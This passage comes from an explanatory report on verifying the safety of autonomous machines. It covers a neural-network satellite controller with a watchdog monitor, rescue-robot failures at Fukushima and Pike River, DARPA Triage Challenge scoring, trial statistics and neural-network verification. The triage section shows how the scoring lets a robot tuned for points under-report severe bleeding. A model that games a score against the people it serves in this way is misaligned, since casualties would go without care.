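| Flight processor connected to a simulator | Slow calculations, faulty messages and commands sent too often | Faults in real sensors and motors |
| Flight hardware connected to a simulator | How the real control board and wheels respond | Whether the simulated motion matches orbit |
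| Robots that imitate the spacecraft's motion | How cameras and software handle real noise, light or contact | Fully weightless motion over full distances |
| Flight | Behaviour in the real environment | Rare failures, because flights are few |

The framework's test case was a neural network that controlled where a satellite about the size of a shoebox pointed a sensor. The sensor had to stay within 30 degrees of its assigned direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. The team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests with the flight processor and eight with flight hardware. In the processor tests, they found an error in how the software calculated its pointing commands and discovered that it was sending new commands before the satellite had settled from the last one. The team skipped the robot stage because the network did not use a camera.

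In orbit, the Sun drifted towards the assigned direction and the two rules conflicted. After about 1,250 seconds, the network gave up its target to turn the sensor away from the Sun, which was the right priority. The simulated orientation was usually within 5 degrees of the real one, with the largest differences after big turns. However, the team ran these simulations after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting position. Nobody knows that position precisely before a flight, so ground tests can predict the general behaviour but not the exact path.

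After launch, the framework uses a program called a watchdog, which the team fitted to simulation data, to monitor the network's internal activity and predict whether the network is about to miss its requirements. On the flight data, the watchdog's forecast began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the satellite stopped meeting the pointing requirement. That would be useful warning for a slow turn, but it is one event, of a kind the simulations had already covered. The framework also adds runtime assurance to act on the watchdog's warnings, but Hobbs and colleagues leave the results of that part to a later paper.

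## How do robots fail at disaster sites, and what must they satisfy there?

Rescuers can sometimes reach a robot that has broken down, which nobody can do for a spacecraft. But robots are sent where it is dangerous for people, so whoever retrieves one takes the risk it was meant to spare them. In the best-documented failures, a person was steering the robot and the cause was ordinary, such as a broken cable or falling water.

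### Eight hours between failures

The most detailed field data are more than twenty years old. Carlson and Murphy (2003), in *Reliability Analysis of Mobile Robots*, analysed two years of failures in 13 ground robots from three manufacturers. The mean time between failures was eight hours, and the robots were fit for use less than half the time. Of the failures, 42% came from the vehicle itself and 29% from the control system.

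Eight hours is long compared with a half-hour mission but short compared with a search that lasts days. If failures occur at a constant rate, the chance that a robot works for t hours without one is

P(no failure) = e^(−t/8)

This gives 94% for half an hour, 61% for four hours and 22% for a twelve-hour shift. The low availability is just as serious. If each robot is fit for use half the time, independently of the others, a team with two robots will have none working a quarter of the time.

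Later work by the same group found broadly similar results. *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) put the mean time between failures at 6 to 20 hours for search-and-rescue and military robots. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined ten studies of 15 models. Only one study covered a real disaster, the response to the World Trade Center attack. Another followed robots in regular use, and the other eight were field tests.

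Batteries, motors and radios have improved since these figures were collected, but nobody seems to have published comparable field data on current machines. DARPA, the US military's research agency, still expects breakdowns in its rescue contest. In its *Systems Competition Rules* (2026), it tells teams to plan for failures and lets them bring one spare for every robot they may deploy.

### Quince at Fukushima

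After the meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, the operator TEPCO needed radiation readings from inside the reactor buildings. Japanese researchers adapted Quince, a tracked rescue robot, and delivered it that June. They expected from their tests that radio would be unreliable inside the buildings, so TEPCO's operators controlled Quince through a cable that trailed behind it.

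On 20 October, on its sixth mission, Quince reached the top floor of the Unit 2 building. The cable broke on the way back, and the robot stopped on the third floor. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Quince had measured 9 millisieverts per hour on the first floor that day and 40 on the third. Japan's normal limit for a nuclear worker is 50 millisieverts in a year, and a worker next to the robot would have reached that limit in 75 minutes.

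TEPCO needed new robots to continue the work. *Japan's Robots*, an article on Nippon.com, reports that Quince 2 and Quince 3 left for Fukushima in February 2012, about four months after the loss. Nuclear Engineering International describes their automatic cable winders and ability to use both cable and radio, but they still needed the cable inside the reactor buildings.

Quince's cable kept the link open behind thick concrete, but it could snag on anything the robot drove around. DARPA's contest bans cables because its courses are too complex for them. Quince's loss also supports giving robots more autonomy, since a robot that could retrace its route without an operator might have driven out after the cable broke.

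Besides communication failures, Asama (2024), a roboticist at the University of Tokyo, lists operator mistakes and radiation damage to electronics among the problems at the plant. The remedies include operator training, better displays, radiation-hardened parts and mechanical systems that need no semiconductors. Robots continued to get stuck. In April 2015, the first one TEPCO sent inside a melted reactor's containment vessel stalled about two-thirds of the way through its planned work.

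### The Pike River mine

On 19 November 2010, methane exploded in New Zealand's Pike River coal mine while 31 men were underground. Two escaped. Rescuers could not safely go in after the other 29 because the mine might explode again.

New Zealand Police's *Rescue teams plan for all eventualities* (2010) reports that a remote-controlled Defence Force robot entered the mine at 6 a.m. on 23 November. The robot normally handled explosive devices. According to the NZ Herald, the army had modified it for the expected conditions, and it coped with dripping water, dust and heat until it drove under a large gush of water about 550 metres in. The water short-circuited it less than a quarter of the way to its goal (*Scientists say robot was 'long shot' in NZealand mine rescue*, 2010).

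The defence minister, Wayne Mapp, said the robot could operate in rain but had been "effectively hit by a waterfall". Price's *Second robot gets ready at Pike River* quotes the local mayor asking why nobody had wrapped it in cling film. Robin Murphy, who co-wrote the reliability studies, told the Science Media Centre, in comments quoted by the NZ Herald, that a mine can short out an ordinary robot, cover its sensors in muck or jam its mechanism even on a floor that a person could easily walk on.

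The next morning the team restarted the robot, and it got about a kilometre into the mine before its battery ran out. On the way it filmed the helmet of one of the men who had escaped, with the lamp still lit. By then a second robot was in the tunnel, a third had arrived from Australia and a fourth was on its way from the United States, according to the Science Media Centre's *Media coverage*.

The mine exploded three more times within nine days, and the authorities declared the 29 men dead after the first of these explosions. The Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience attributes the deaths to the original blast or the toxic air it left. The robot went in more than three days after that blast, when the men may already have been dead. No one outside the mine could know whether they were, and the NZ Herald reports that the families reacted with anger and disbelief to another delay.

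### What a failed robot costs

When a robot fails while someone is waiting for help, the main harm is the delay. DARPA's rules define a casualty with life-threatening bleeding as one who needs treatment within five minutes. For that casualty, a ten-minute restart can be as bad as never sending the robot.

A robot that breaks down can also block the way. Price's report describes the first Pike River machine as stranded in the main access tunnel, which later robots and any rescuers would have to use. DARPA lets ground robots weigh up to 200 kg, and one person could not drag a machine of that weight aside. Retrieving it then requires a second operation amid the same gas, radiation or loose rubble.

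A rescue robot can make the disaster worse by igniting gas or by shifting debris that was holding up a wall. It can also lead people to take risks they would otherwise have avoided. If a commander has planned a search around a robot that then fails, the commander must either wait for another or send rescuers in its place.

These costs are rarely reported. New Zealand's police put the cost of the whole Pike River search, rescue and recovery at almost $11 million, but that figure does not show how much the failed robot added.

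### No sparks, and a way out

Methane can explode when it makes up about 5% to 15% of the air, and a spark too weak to feel is enough to ignite it. Engineers can limit the energy in a circuit so that no fault can ignite the gas, or put the electrical parts in a housing strong enough to contain an explosion. The first method suits sensors and radios. Motors that can drag an adult need much more power, so they usually need the housing, whose weight makes the robot slower and harder to recover. A gas sensor adds protection if the robot turns back early, for example when an alarm sounds at 1% methane, a fifth of the lowest explosive concentration.

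The robot must also keep enough energy to return. If driving out takes as much energy as driving in, it must turn round before the battery is half empty, and earlier if it needs a reserve for detours. A commander may still choose a one-way trip when lives depend on it, but should know beforehand that the robot may block the passage.

When the radio link drops, the right response depends on where the robot is and what it is doing.

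| Robot | What happens if it just stops | What is usually better |
|---|---|---|
| Ground robot in a tunnel | It blocks the passage and stays out of contact | Drive back along its own track until the link returns |
| Drone outdoors | It hovers until the battery runs low | Fly back to the launch point |
| Drone in a building | It hovers until the battery runs low, and may drift into a wall | Land where it is |
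| Robot dragging a casualty | The person stays in the smoke or gas | Continue to an agreed safe point if the way is clear |
| Legged robot | It falls over if stopping cuts the motor power | Stand still with the motors on |

DARPA warns in its rules that the standard response for drones, flying back to the launch point, is hazardous indoors, and it advises teams to make small drones land in place. It also requires that the organisers' emergency stop pause a ground robot without cutting the power it needs to stay standing.

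Engineers have formally verified a stop function for a nuclear inspection robot, but such a function helps only where stopping is the right response. Driving back without an operator is riskier in some ways than stopping. The robot must store its route and detect any rubble that has since fallen across it, and it may meet rescuers coming the other way.

An emergency stop may also come too late to protect a casualty. Under DARPA's rules, a ground robot may drive at 5 metres per second and must stay at least 2 metres from any casualty, a distance it could cover in 0.4 seconds. The team's wireless stop is allowed up to 30 seconds to halt the robot. The robot must therefore protect casualties mainly by detecting people and slowing down near them on its own.

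Robots that handle casualties need a limit on the force they apply. The dummies in the European Land Robot Trial weigh 70 kg. If friction is half the dummy's weight, dragging one takes about 340 newtons, roughly the force needed to lift 35 kg. If a person's foot catches in rubble while the robot keeps driving, the extra pull goes through their joints. A limit of 450 newtons would stop the robot soon after the snag, while a limit of 350 would stop it at every bump and might keep it from ever getting the person out.

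### Standard tests for response robots

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has worked with the standards body ASTM International on tests that let buyers compare response robots. Each test measures one ability, such as crossing a gap, climbing stairs, driving over ramps or keeping a radio link at a distance. The operator sits out of sight of the course and works from the robot's cameras, as in a real search. The testers count completed repetitions and record the time.

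A common target is 80% reliability with 80% confidence. Ten successes in a row meet it, as do thirty repetitions with no more than three failures. A robot with a true success rate of 80% would pass the first test about 11% of the time and the second about 12% of the time, so passing either is reasonable evidence that a robot's true rate is above 80%.

But 80% is a low standard for a rescue, because a robot that clears each obstacle 80% of the time will get past three in a row only 51% of the time. The result also applies only to one version of the robot with one operator, and a less experienced operator may do worse. Ramps and stairs do not test for waterfalls, radiation, explosive gas or a cable caught on a door frame, so the Pike River robot could have passed every terrain test and still failed after 550 metres.

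### Carrying a casualty out

*Development and control of a military rescue robot for casualty extraction task* (Choi et al., 2019) describes a South Korean robot with two arms on a tracked base, designed to lift a wounded soldier and carry them off the battlefield. Carrying avoids the snags and scrapes of dragging, but the robot can drop the person or topple over with them.

A simple calculation with invented but plausible numbers shows how easily it could topple. Suppose a 400 kg robot has its centre of mass 0.4 metres behind the front edge of its tracks and 0.7 metres above the ground. It holds a 100 kg soldier, including equipment, 0.6 metres in front of that edge and 1 metre up. On level ground it is stable, because 400 × 0.4 = 160 on one side outweighs 100 × 0.6 = 60 on the other. Facing down a slope of angle θ, both weights shift forwards relative to the edge, and the robot tips when

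400 × (0.4 − 0.7 tan θ) < 100 × (0.6 + tan θ)

This happens at about 15 degrees, and most stairs are at least twice as steep. The robot would have to lean back, hold the soldier closer or go down backwards.

Robots that carry casualties are still rare. The robots of the team that won DARPA's contest in 2026 do not move anyone, and Maryland Today, the magazine of the team's university, lists moving victims to safety among the team's future aims.

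### The DARPA Triage Challenge

Triage means sorting casualties by how urgently they need care. When casualties outnumber medics, treating them in the wrong order can kill someone whom prompt treatment would have saved. The DARPA Triage Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2026, tested whether drones and ground robots could do the first sorting within minutes. Actors and manikins with simulated injuries played the casualties. The robots could not touch them, and the software had to find and assess them without human help, though people could steer the robots on some courses.

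The winning system, from the University of Maryland's RoboScout team, first sends drones with ordinary and thermal cameras to survey the site and mark each person on a map. Robot dogs and AI models on a base station help with the assessment. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (2025) presents another team's system, which also uses a vision-language model (a network that turns images into text) to describe each victim so that responders can find them.

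The software puts each casualty into one of five classes: severe bleeding, breathing trouble, less urgent and able to walk, less urgent and unable to walk, or dead. These labels influence which casualties medics reach first. The EU AI Act classifies emergency triage systems as high-risk.

The most dangerous label may be "dead", which DARPA defines as unresponsive with no detectable vital signs. An unconscious person whose chest is hidden by rubble can meet this definition while alive, because a sensor gives the same reading when it cannot detect breathing as when breathing has stopped. Casualties labeled "dead" go into the lowest of four evacuation priorities.

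### A missed casualty against a false alarm

One course in the 2026 final tested how quickly robots could find casualties in 15 minutes. DARPA divided the run into 5-second intervals and calculated

score = 100 × Σ(L − 0.5 × K) ÷ (C × T)

where L is the number of casualties found by each interval, K is the number of false alarms by then, C is the number of casualties and T is the number of intervals, here 180. A negative result counts as zero.

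On a course with 20 casualties, one found after 3 minutes counts for the remaining 144 intervals and earns 100 × 144 ÷ (20 × 180) = 4 points. A false alarm at the same moment loses 2 points. We can now compare two robots that send all their reports at 3 minutes.

| | Cautious robot | Eager robot |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties found | 16 | 19 |
| Casualties missed | 4 | 1 |
| False alarms | 0 | 6 |
| Score | 16 × 4 = 64 | 19 × 4 − 6 × 2 = 64 |

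The two robots score the same, but the cautious one leaves three more people unfound, while the eager one sends medics to six places where there is nobody. If each false alarm takes a medic two minutes, a lone medic loses 12 minutes, more than twice as long as a badly bleeding casualty can wait. Six medics would lose two minutes each. The eager robot is therefore probably better for a large rescue team but could be worse for a single medic, so no fixed penalty is right for every disaster.

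The penalty also determines when a robot should report an uncertain sighting. If the chance of a real casualty is p, reporting raises the expected score when p > 0.5 × (1 − p), that is, when p is above one third. This assumes the robot cannot report later. If it can get a clear look by waiting a minute, it will often score higher by waiting, because it cannot withdraw a report.

Other parts of the scoring treat unequal mistakes as equal. In 2025, DARPA's *Systems Competition* gave a team 4 points for correctly reporting whether a casualty was bleeding severely and deducted 2 for a wrong answer in either direction. Suppose a robot estimates a 40% chance of severe bleeding. Reporting "absent" would earn 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 2 = 1.6 points on average, while reporting "present" would earn only 0.4. A robot tuned for the highest score would therefore report no severe bleeding, although a medic would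 want to check. The 2026 course for rapid triage similarly gave the same penalty for mistaking a bleeding casualty for a dead one as for misjudging whether someone with a minor injury could walk.

The threshold for the casualty-finding prize was also modest. A team had to find at least 60% of casualties, so in a disaster with 54 casualties, a robot could miss 21 people and still meet it.

### Medics and machines together

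The grand prize depended on a different course, in which medics used the robots' reports to find and treat people. The score had five parts:

- 20% for urgent casualties whom medics reached in time
- 25% for finding casualties quickly
- 25% for sorting them quickly
- 15% for putting them in the right order for evacuation
- 15% for choosing the right ones for the first vehicles

A team earned 15 extra points if its robots worked without remote control for at least 60% of the run. The scoring formula covers much more than lives saved, although DARPA describes the grand prize as rewarding the most lives saved on this course. If ten casualties would die without treatment, each one treated in time adds 2 points directly, so the autonomy bonus equals the direct points for treating seven and a half of them. The gap is smaller than it looks, because finding and sorting casualties quickly also helps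 the medics.

The medics entered after ten minutes, and the simulated casualties did not start to deteriorate until then. Real casualties with severe bleeding might have died by then. The course therefore gives the robots ten minutes in which no casualty gets worse, and measures how well they guide the medics after that.

### Who won, and how much it shows

The final took place in November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site in Texas. *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) describes the scenario as a tornado that had just hit an open-air market. The 54 casualties were in collapsed buildings, basements and cars, or lying or walking around outside. RoboScout won the $1.5 million grand prize with custom-built drones and three Boston Dynamics Spot robot dogs.

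The runner-up was DART, a team unrelated to NASA's spacecraft of the same name. It had the highest score in 2024, according to DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events*, and again in 2025. In the final it won three of the four component tests: finding casualties, sorting them quickly and assessing their injuries. RoboScout won only the fourth, measuring vital signs, but did better in the championship with medics.

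One explanation is that good components do not guarantee a good system, since medics also need information they can use quickly. Another is chance, because each finalist had only one championship run and a single lost drone could have changed the order. DARPA's list of winners includes prizes but not scores, so it does not show how close the result was or how many casualties each team missed.

The 2025 scores show that performance can depend heavily on the site, so a robot's failure rate at one disaster site is a weak guide to its failure rate at the next. DART scored 536 in one of the two scenarios and 192 in the other, where three teams beat it. UAS-DTU scored 109 in the first and 278 in the second. The scenarios may have offered different numbers of points, but that would not explain why the ranking changed.

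Published accuracy figures can also leave out the worst runs. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025) evaluates a triage system that faced a battlefield, a convoy ambush and a plane crash. Its analysis covers only the first two, where the system ran stably, because technical problems limited the data from the plane crash. This exclusion is reasonable in a study of how well the software interprets its data, but an estimate of residual risk has to count such a run as a failure, because the software's accuracy elsewhere would not have helped a casualty at the crash site.

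### Robots and drones with rescue services in 2025 and 2026

Outside competitions, recent systems mostly give responders information and leave the decisions to them. Texas A&M (2026) reports that people from 63 agencies in 14 US states and Puerto Rico have trained on CLARKE, an AI tool that colour-codes individual buildings by how badly a disaster has damaged them. Although CLARKE only provides information, a wrong colour could send searchers to the wrong street. The number of agencies trained does not show how often they have used the tool in a disaster or how often it was wrong.

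Some emergency services are still testing ground robots. Newsroom America's *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (2026) describes a test by the US Department of Homeland Security in El Paso, Texas. Responders assessed Cerberus, a remotely controlled version of Spot with cameras and an arm, and portable radios that relay signals to one another deep inside buildings, where ordinary coverage is unreliable. Such a network could have given Quince a wireless link. It can route around a lost radio if another is in range, but a long corridor or mine tunnel may have only one chain of radios, which a single failure would break.

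## How much testing would show that such a machine is safe enough?

SRT-H clipped and cut all eight of its test gallbladders, and Perseverance completed both of its AI-planned drives. A machine with a high failure rate can still have a perfect record over so few trials. A short formula gives the highest plausible failure rate for a machine with such a record, and the number of trials needed to show that a machine meets a safety target.

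### What a run of successes shows

Suppose a robot fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, so one result has no effect on the next. The chance of n successes in a row is then

(1 − p)^n

If p is large, a long run of successes is unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would have made the run less than 5% likely. The largest p that remains satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so

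p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a robot completes n independent trials without a failure, and n is more than about 30, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A robot with a higher failure rate would complete that many trials without a failure less than 5% of the time.

SRT-H succeeded in all eight trials, so the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or 31%. Its true failure rate may be much lower, but eight trials can't reliably distinguish a robot that fails three times in ten from one that almost never fails.

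Surgeons have made this mistake with their own results. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied the formula to published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations. None of the series included a major blood vessel injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb. The true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

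The same formula, turned round, gives the length of a test.

| Target | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 100 operations | About 300 operations |
| Fewer than 83 injuries and deaths per 100,000 operations, the reported rate for surgeon-controlled robots up to 2013 | About 3,600 operations |
| Fewer than 8.2 deaths per 100,000 operations, the reported rate for the same robots | About 36,000 operations |
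| Fewer than 1 failure in a billion hours | About 3 billion hours |

Three billion hours is about 340,000 years for one machine, or 340 years for a thousand machines running day and night.

A robot is likely to pass only if it is much safer than the target. One that harmed patients at half the present rate would have only a 22% chance of completing 3,600 operations without an injury or death. At a tenth of the present rate, its chance would be 74%. If one patient is injured, the trial needs about 5,700 operations in total to show that the robot meets the same target.

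The surgical comparison is also biased against the new robot. The figure of 83 includes only events reported to the FDA, while clinical trial staff would look for every injury. The new robot could therefore appear more dangerous than the old ones because people watched it more closely.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formula holds only if the trials are independent, the software stays the same and the test conditions match those in use. A different assumption fails first in each field.

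In hospital surgery, the software would probably not stay unchanged for long enough to complete the test. A team performing ten operations a week would need almost seven years to reach 3,600, and the developers would want to retrain the robot long before then. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in the repaired program is to run it for a long time without a failure. Strictly, the count should therefore restart at zero after each retraining. Earlier successes are still some evidence if the change is small, though the rabbit study showed that a lower error after training need not mean a safer robot. Successful laboratory operations on pig gallbladders are hard to add to the count because organs outside the body do not bleed.

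A one-off spacecraft gets no repeat trials. Months of uneventful cruising provide little evidence about a landing, so Schiaparelli had only one relevant trial. Had it landed safely, the upper bound on its failure rate would have been 95%. Several identical craft would provide more trials, but if they all flew in similar conditions, none of those trials might reveal a fault that appears in other conditions.

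The main problem in testing rescue robots is that every disaster site is different. If a robot had found all 54 casualties in DARPA's 2026 final, and each counted as an independent trial, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be 5.4%. But the casualties shared the same weather, light and radio conditions, so as evidence about the next disaster they are closer to a single trial. A buyer would learn more from testing the robot on ten casualties at each of six sites than on sixty at one site.

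### How low does the failure rate have to be?

The number of trials needed depends on the target level of risk, which engineers cannot set by calculation alone. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) defines tolerable risk as the level that society accepts in a particular context. The tolerable risk for the same aircraft can differ between commercial and military service, and people may accept more risk from a new invention than from an established one.

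The best-known threshold, and the one people most often propose for AI, is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for aircraft, which He and colleagues take from European certification rules. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this limit for a critical system would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. An aircraft has many critical systems, so they do not consider the limit unreasonable. However, the requirement for civil transport aircraft, as they quote it, excludes software faults, so aviation did not apply the limit to its own software.

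For self-driving cars, He and colleagues cite a crash rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population", which half the respondents in a 2019 survey found acceptable. They give no time period or distance, so the figure cannot be converted into hours or miles of testing. It also reflects public opinion, which could change after one widely reported crash.

He and colleagues offer no threshold for robots that handle items, or for surgery, rescue or spacecraft. The rules in the three fields mostly limit risk in other ways. Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer of a medical device decides what level of risk is acceptable. The space station's two-fault rule is based on the number of failures and does not require a probability. NIST's target of 80% reliability is for tasks such as crossing a gap, and a robot could meet it while injuring casualties.

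One alternative is to compare the machine with whatever it would replace. Littlewood and Strigini remarked in 1993 that surgery was known to fail fairly often, so a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk, partly by operating where human surgeons could not. The same reasoning applies to a rescue robot when nobody would be sent otherwise. It is less useful for a servicing spacecraft, because it leaves out the danger to other satellites.

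### Why testing alone cannot show one failure in a billion hours

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so running one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years. They also examined several ways to shorten the test.

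Engineers can fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs with one bug removed and on less than 0.08% with six removed. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because bugs that cause frequent failures appear early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

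Another approach is to have three teams write the program separately and use the majority output. If each version were wrong once in a million inputs and the versions failed independently, two would be wrong together about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence predicts. An input that is difficult for one team is often difficult for the others. Butler and Finelli add that a century of testing could miss a rare shared failure, while engineers believed the system was hundreds of times more reliable than it is.

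Faster testing helps only with systems that make decisions infrequently. If a program makes one decision a day and engineers can test each decision in a tenth of a second, they can reach the target in about 16 months. A program that plans a rover's daily route comes close to this case, if engineers can also check its answers that quickly. Faster testing doesn't help with a controller that adjusts a blade ten times a second, because it makes 360,000 decisions in a ten-hour mission and any of them could fail.

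Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a test. If the observer knows nothing about the system beforehand and it then runs for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

P(no failure) = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A machine that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, and about a 0.1% chance of running another million. An engineer who expects a million must have had strong reasons before the test began. Good design and a successful earlier product can provide some of those reasons, but the two researchers found that even combined evidence was far from enough to show that a system meets the most demanding targets.

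These arguments concern extreme reliability and have less force for lower targets. Butler and Finelli call anything between one failure in 1,000 hours and one in 10 million "moderate". If a robotic operation lasts two hours, 83 events per 100,000 operations is about one in 2,400 hours, within that range. A trial of 3,600 operations would be expensive but possible. Rescue robots that break down every eight hours need no such trial, since a few days of ordinary use would expose the problem. Littlewood and Strigini later reviewed their own argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They complain that other authors credit them with a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They never set one, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can afford.

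Learned components start far from the strictest safety targets. The National Academies note that a 5% error rate is excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, whereas critical subsystems may have to fail less than once in a billion. They consider that gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone. But the two figures measure different things, since a misread image need not cause an accident if the next image corrects it or another sensor disagrees. The gap is therefore a better reason to add safeguards around the network than to ban it.

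### Making rare failures common in a simulator

Simulated trials are much cheaper than real ones, but measuring the rate of a rare failure still takes a great many of them. Consider a hypothetical satellite that uses a camera to approach its target. Glare from the Sun affects 1 approach in 10,000, and the satellite collides in 1% of those, so its overall failure rate is one in a million. If glare were as rare in the simulation as it is in orbit, engineers would need about 100 million runs to see 100 collisions, which is enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 10%.

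Importance sampling reduces this number by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for the difference. Each run gets a weight:

weight = probability of the condition in real use ÷ its probability in the simulator

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs.

Suppose the engineers put glare in half the runs. A run with glare then has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002. In 20,000 runs, about 10,000 have glare and about 100 of those end in a collision, so the estimate is

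100 × 0.0002 ÷ 20,000 = 0.000001

This is the same answer, with about the same precision, from one five-thousandth of the runs.

Engineers may not know in advance which conditions are dangerous. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a method in which engineers first use a surrogate, a simpler model that predicts where the boundary between safe and unsafe scenarios lies. They use its predictions to choose further tests near that boundary, then sample more heavily from the region where failures are likely. He and colleagues report that researchers have used importance sampling to evaluate self-driving cars, and they recommend extending it to other embodied AI systems.

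The saving is real only if the simulator is right, and the satellite example can go wrong in three ways:

- Glare may be more common than the engineers assumed. If it affects 1 approach in 1,000, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate.
- The simulated glare may be too mild. If it causes a collision in 0.1% of affected runs instead of 1%, the estimate is ten times too low.
- The satellite may also fail for a reason unrelated to glare. Suppose a valve sticks and causes a collision in 1 approach in 100,000. The 10,000 runs without glare have about a 90% chance of missing it, although it is ten times as dangerous as the glare.

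More runs would not correct the first two errors. They would eventually reveal the third if the simulator included sticking valves, but a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000 under ordinary conditions would still be consistent with 10,000 failure-free runs without glare. That is 300 times the estimate for the whole mission, so the engineers cannot focus only on glare.

Errors like these have already misled spacecraft engineers. The simulators for Schiaparelli and DART left out conditions that led to the failures, so better sampling of simulated cases would not have revealed the problems. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that as computing made long tests easier to run, doubt shifted to the test equipment and to the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each result was correct. For example, a surgical simulator might count an operation as a success when the last clip closes, although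 a burned bile duct can start to leak days later.

Physical tests can check part of the simulation if engineers also concentrate them on the dangerous condition. In the satellite example, they could shine a bright lamp at the camera in a laboratory mock-up. About 300 such approaches without a collision would show, with 95% confidence, that glare causes a collision in less than 1% of the approaches where it occurs. If glare occurs in 1 approach in 10,000, it would then cause a collision in fewer than one approach in a million. This assumes that the lamp is a fair substitute for the Sun and that the engineers know how often glare occurs in orbit.

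## What can be proved about a machine that learns?

Testing cannot show that a controller fails less than once in a billion hours, but a proof can cover situations nobody has tested. A learned policy has no written rules to check, so engineers often don't try to prove that it is safe. Instead, they put a small conventional program between the policy and the motors, and prove that this program never passes on a command that would break a stated safety rule.

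Runtime assurance pairs a primary controller, which can be a learned policy, with a simpler backup controller that engineers have verified. A monitor switches control of the machine between them. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes this approach as particularly useful when the primary controller is too complex to verify completely in advance. A spacecraft's safe mode is a rudimentary version, but it reacts to a fault that has already happened, while the monitor predicts what a command would do next.

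The proof assumes nothing about the policy, so developers can retrain the policy without repeating the proof. Strictly speaking, a count of failure-free trials has to start again after retraining. However, the proof covers only the stated rule, so developers still need tests to show that the machine does its job.

### Checking the network itself

The more direct approach is to prove a property of the network. A verification tool takes a range of inputs and calculates limits on every output the network could produce from them. If the limits are too loose to show whether the property holds, the tool splits the range into smaller pieces and repeats the calculation on each. It ends with a proof, a counterexample or no answer in the time allowed.

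*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The size of the networks and the difficulty of the proofs both varied greatly.

| Network | Adjustable numbers | Inputs | What the tools check |
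|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and stability certificates for controllers | 275 to about 4,000 | 2 to 6 | A condition that must hold across a whole region of states |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Ten rules about the turns it advises |
| Image classifiers for small pictures | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | The label for one picture stays the same if the pixels change slightly |
| A large image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | The same, for changes to anything from one pixel to all of them |

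A control network has a few inputs with a physical meaning, such as distance and speed, so engineers can state what should happen across whole ranges of them. Nobody can write down in pixels what a bile duct looks like, so the tools for image networks start from one picture that the network classifies correctly and check the pictures closest to it. One set of problems for cameras on indoor robots covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof over that range is little help to a surgical robot whose camera moves several centimetres.

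Even these narrow properties can be hard to prove. One network in the report, trained to be easier to verify, classified 83.5% of a standard set of test pictures correctly. A tool could prove for only 66.0% of the pictures that the answer would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. A wider version of the network classified 85.4% correctly, but the proven share fell to 60.3%. The tool ran out of time on 14% of the pictures, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

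The tools are complicated programs with bugs. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample, including the winner, which gave one such answer. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its two developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Tools may therefore improve quickly, but even with a faster tool, someone must still state the property to be checked.

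### A braking rule for docking

A monitor needs a rule that it can check quickly, and docking provides a simple one. Suppose a spacecraft is approaching a satellite at speed v and can brake at a rate a. It takes v/a seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it travels v²/(2a). If the satellite is at distance r, the craft can stop in time only if

r − v²/(2a) ≥ 0

With r = 50 metres and a = 0.01 metres per second squared, the highest safe speed is 1 metre per second.

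The real limit is lower because the craft does not know its exact position and cannot respond at once. Let e be the largest possible position error and τ the delay before braking starts. The craft may be e metres closer than it appears, and it covers another vτ metres before it begins to slow down:

(r − e) − vτ − v²/(2a) ≥ 0

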